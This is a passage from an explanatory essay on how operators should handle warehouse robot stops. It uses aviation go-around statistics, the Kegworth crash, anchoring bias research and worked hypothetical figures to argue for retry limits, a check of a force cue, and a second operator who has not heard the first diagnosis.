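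The rule's designers need to know much less than a diagnostician. They need a measurement that tends to become abnormal in many kinds of failure, and a response that is safe in nearly all of them. A robot's software can count retries or measure force without identifying the fault, and stopping the arm over a bin is usually harmless. But a robot holding a heavy load above someone's head may need to lower it before stopping.

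Limits also miss any failure that stays within them. According to the final report of the Flight Safety Foundation's go-around project, in just over half of the runway excursions in a 16-year period, the approach was fully stable and the flight became unstable only during the landing. Likewise, a robot that moves smoothly to the right place without the object it was supposed to carry would stay within a limit on force or retries.

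People also often ignore limits. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews go around on only 3% of unstable approaches. The problem may be getting worse. AIN's *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that the Civil Aviation Authority has found a worrying trend in incident reports and airline data. Like Berman and Dismukes, the regulator warns that uneventful landings can mislead crews.

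The project report gives further reasons. Pilots consider the current limits unrealistic, and managers rarely follow up when crews ignore them. The pilots' view has some merit, since the report acknowledges that the Foundation's own guidance may call for go-arounds when the risk is very low. Crews also report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

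It is uncertain how many accidents better compliance would prevent. The report estimates that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions and 54% of all accidents. It apparently reached the second figure by multiplying 83% by 65%, the share of accidents that occur during approach and landing. The 54% figure doesn't follow, because many of those accidents are not runway excursions. Estimates of how often unstable approaches contribute to approach and landing accidents also range from two-thirds, in the historical Foundation data that AIN cites, to 26%, in IATA's data for 2016 to 2020.

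Berman and Dismukes advise airlines to publish their limits as firm rules instead of guidelines, and to train and check crews on that basis. The project report favours automatic alerts as potentially the single most effective way to improve these decisions. It also recommends that managers look into every unstable landing without punishing the crew. A robot company can go further than an alert and have its software block a third retry.

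### A second person who has not heard the answer

The evidence for asking someone else is weaker. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* cites a 41-study review that listed help from colleagues, experts and tools among the effective ways to reduce misdiagnosis. This finding groups a colleague's opinion with computer programs, and it does not show whether the colleague should hear the first diagnosis before giving an opinion.

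The simulator trial with the false label of pulmonary embolism suggests that the second operator should not hear the first operator's explanation before assessing the stop herself. If second operators did as well as the physicians in that trial, they would correct about 95 of every 100 misread stops if they had not heard the explanation, and about 65 if they had. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the trial was small and its physicians were making a first diagnosis.

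If the commander at Kegworth had asked the first officer to say nothing while he read the instruments himself, he might still have missed the vibration gauge, but he would have had a separate chance to see it.

When the first operator's diagnosis is right, withholding it makes the second operator spend time working out what her colleague already knew. The diagnosis is also hard to withhold, because a log that shows two retries suggests a jam. She should see the recording and the sensor readings first, and the log only after she has given her own explanation.

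### One takeover from start to finish

The procedure below combines these remedies for a hypothetical case in which the warehouse arm halts over a bin of parcels in the new glossy wrapping. The times are invented.

| Step | What happens | Time | Tested with robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The arm stays still and the retry button is locked | Lasts through the next two steps | Untested as a way to prevent misreading |
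| Name the presumed fault | The operator selects "jam", and the screen shows the force reading a jam should give | 4 seconds | Untested |
| Check one discriminating cue | She compares that with the actual reading | 3 seconds | Software uses force readings to detect failed grasps, but the check is untested with operators |
| Retry, twice at most | The button unlocks only if the reading fits | 10 seconds each | A fixed software rule has helped a simulated robot recover, but a retry limit is untested with operators |
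| Pass to a second operator | A colleague judges the recording without seeing the word "jam" | 60 seconds | Untested |

The operator selects "jam". According to the screen, the parcel should push back, but the force reading is close to zero. So the button stays locked and the stop goes to her colleague, who sees that the parcels lie apart and the gripper has closed on nothing. If the colleague can't explain the stop either, the arm stays still until an engineer looks at it.

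If the reading had looked normal, the operator would have ordered a retry, and then another. After the second failure, the software would have escalated the stop, even if she was sure that one more attempt would clear the jam.

To estimate the drawbacks, we can use the earlier warehouse example, where 1,000 stops include 950 jams and 50 new faults. The reading is near zero in 5% of the jams and 70% of the new faults. We assume that each retry clears 80% of jams and never clears a new fault. The table compares the full procedure with one that keeps the retry limit and the second operator but lets the first operator retry immediately.

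| For every 1,000 stops | Retry at once | Name the fault and check first |
|---|---|---|
| New faults that receive a retry | 50 | 15 |
| Jams passed to the second operator | 38 | about 84 |
| All stops passed to the second operator | 88 | about 134 |
| Total time | 4.9 hours | 7.3 hours |

The check prevents mistaken retries on 35 new faults. It takes about 2 hours 20 minutes in total and sends 46 more jams to the second operator, nearly all of which a retry would have cleared. That is about four minutes for each mistaken retry prevented, so the check is worthwhile if the damage and lost work from retrying a new fault take more than four minutes on average to make up. Making up for a bent gripper would take far longer than that, while a harmless nudge would take far less.

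A limit of one retry would prevent a second attempt on the remaining 15 new faults, but would pass on about 144 more jams. A limit of two therefore seems reasonable here, unless the second attempt does much more damage than the first.

These figures make the check look more reliable than it is, because the designers chose a cue they knew would reveal this fault. A fault nobody has seen might leave the force reading normal. If the reading were near zero in only 5% of the new faults, the same rate as in jams, the check would catch two or three of the 50. The retry limit would have to stop the others after two attempts, without anyone having worked out what was wrong.
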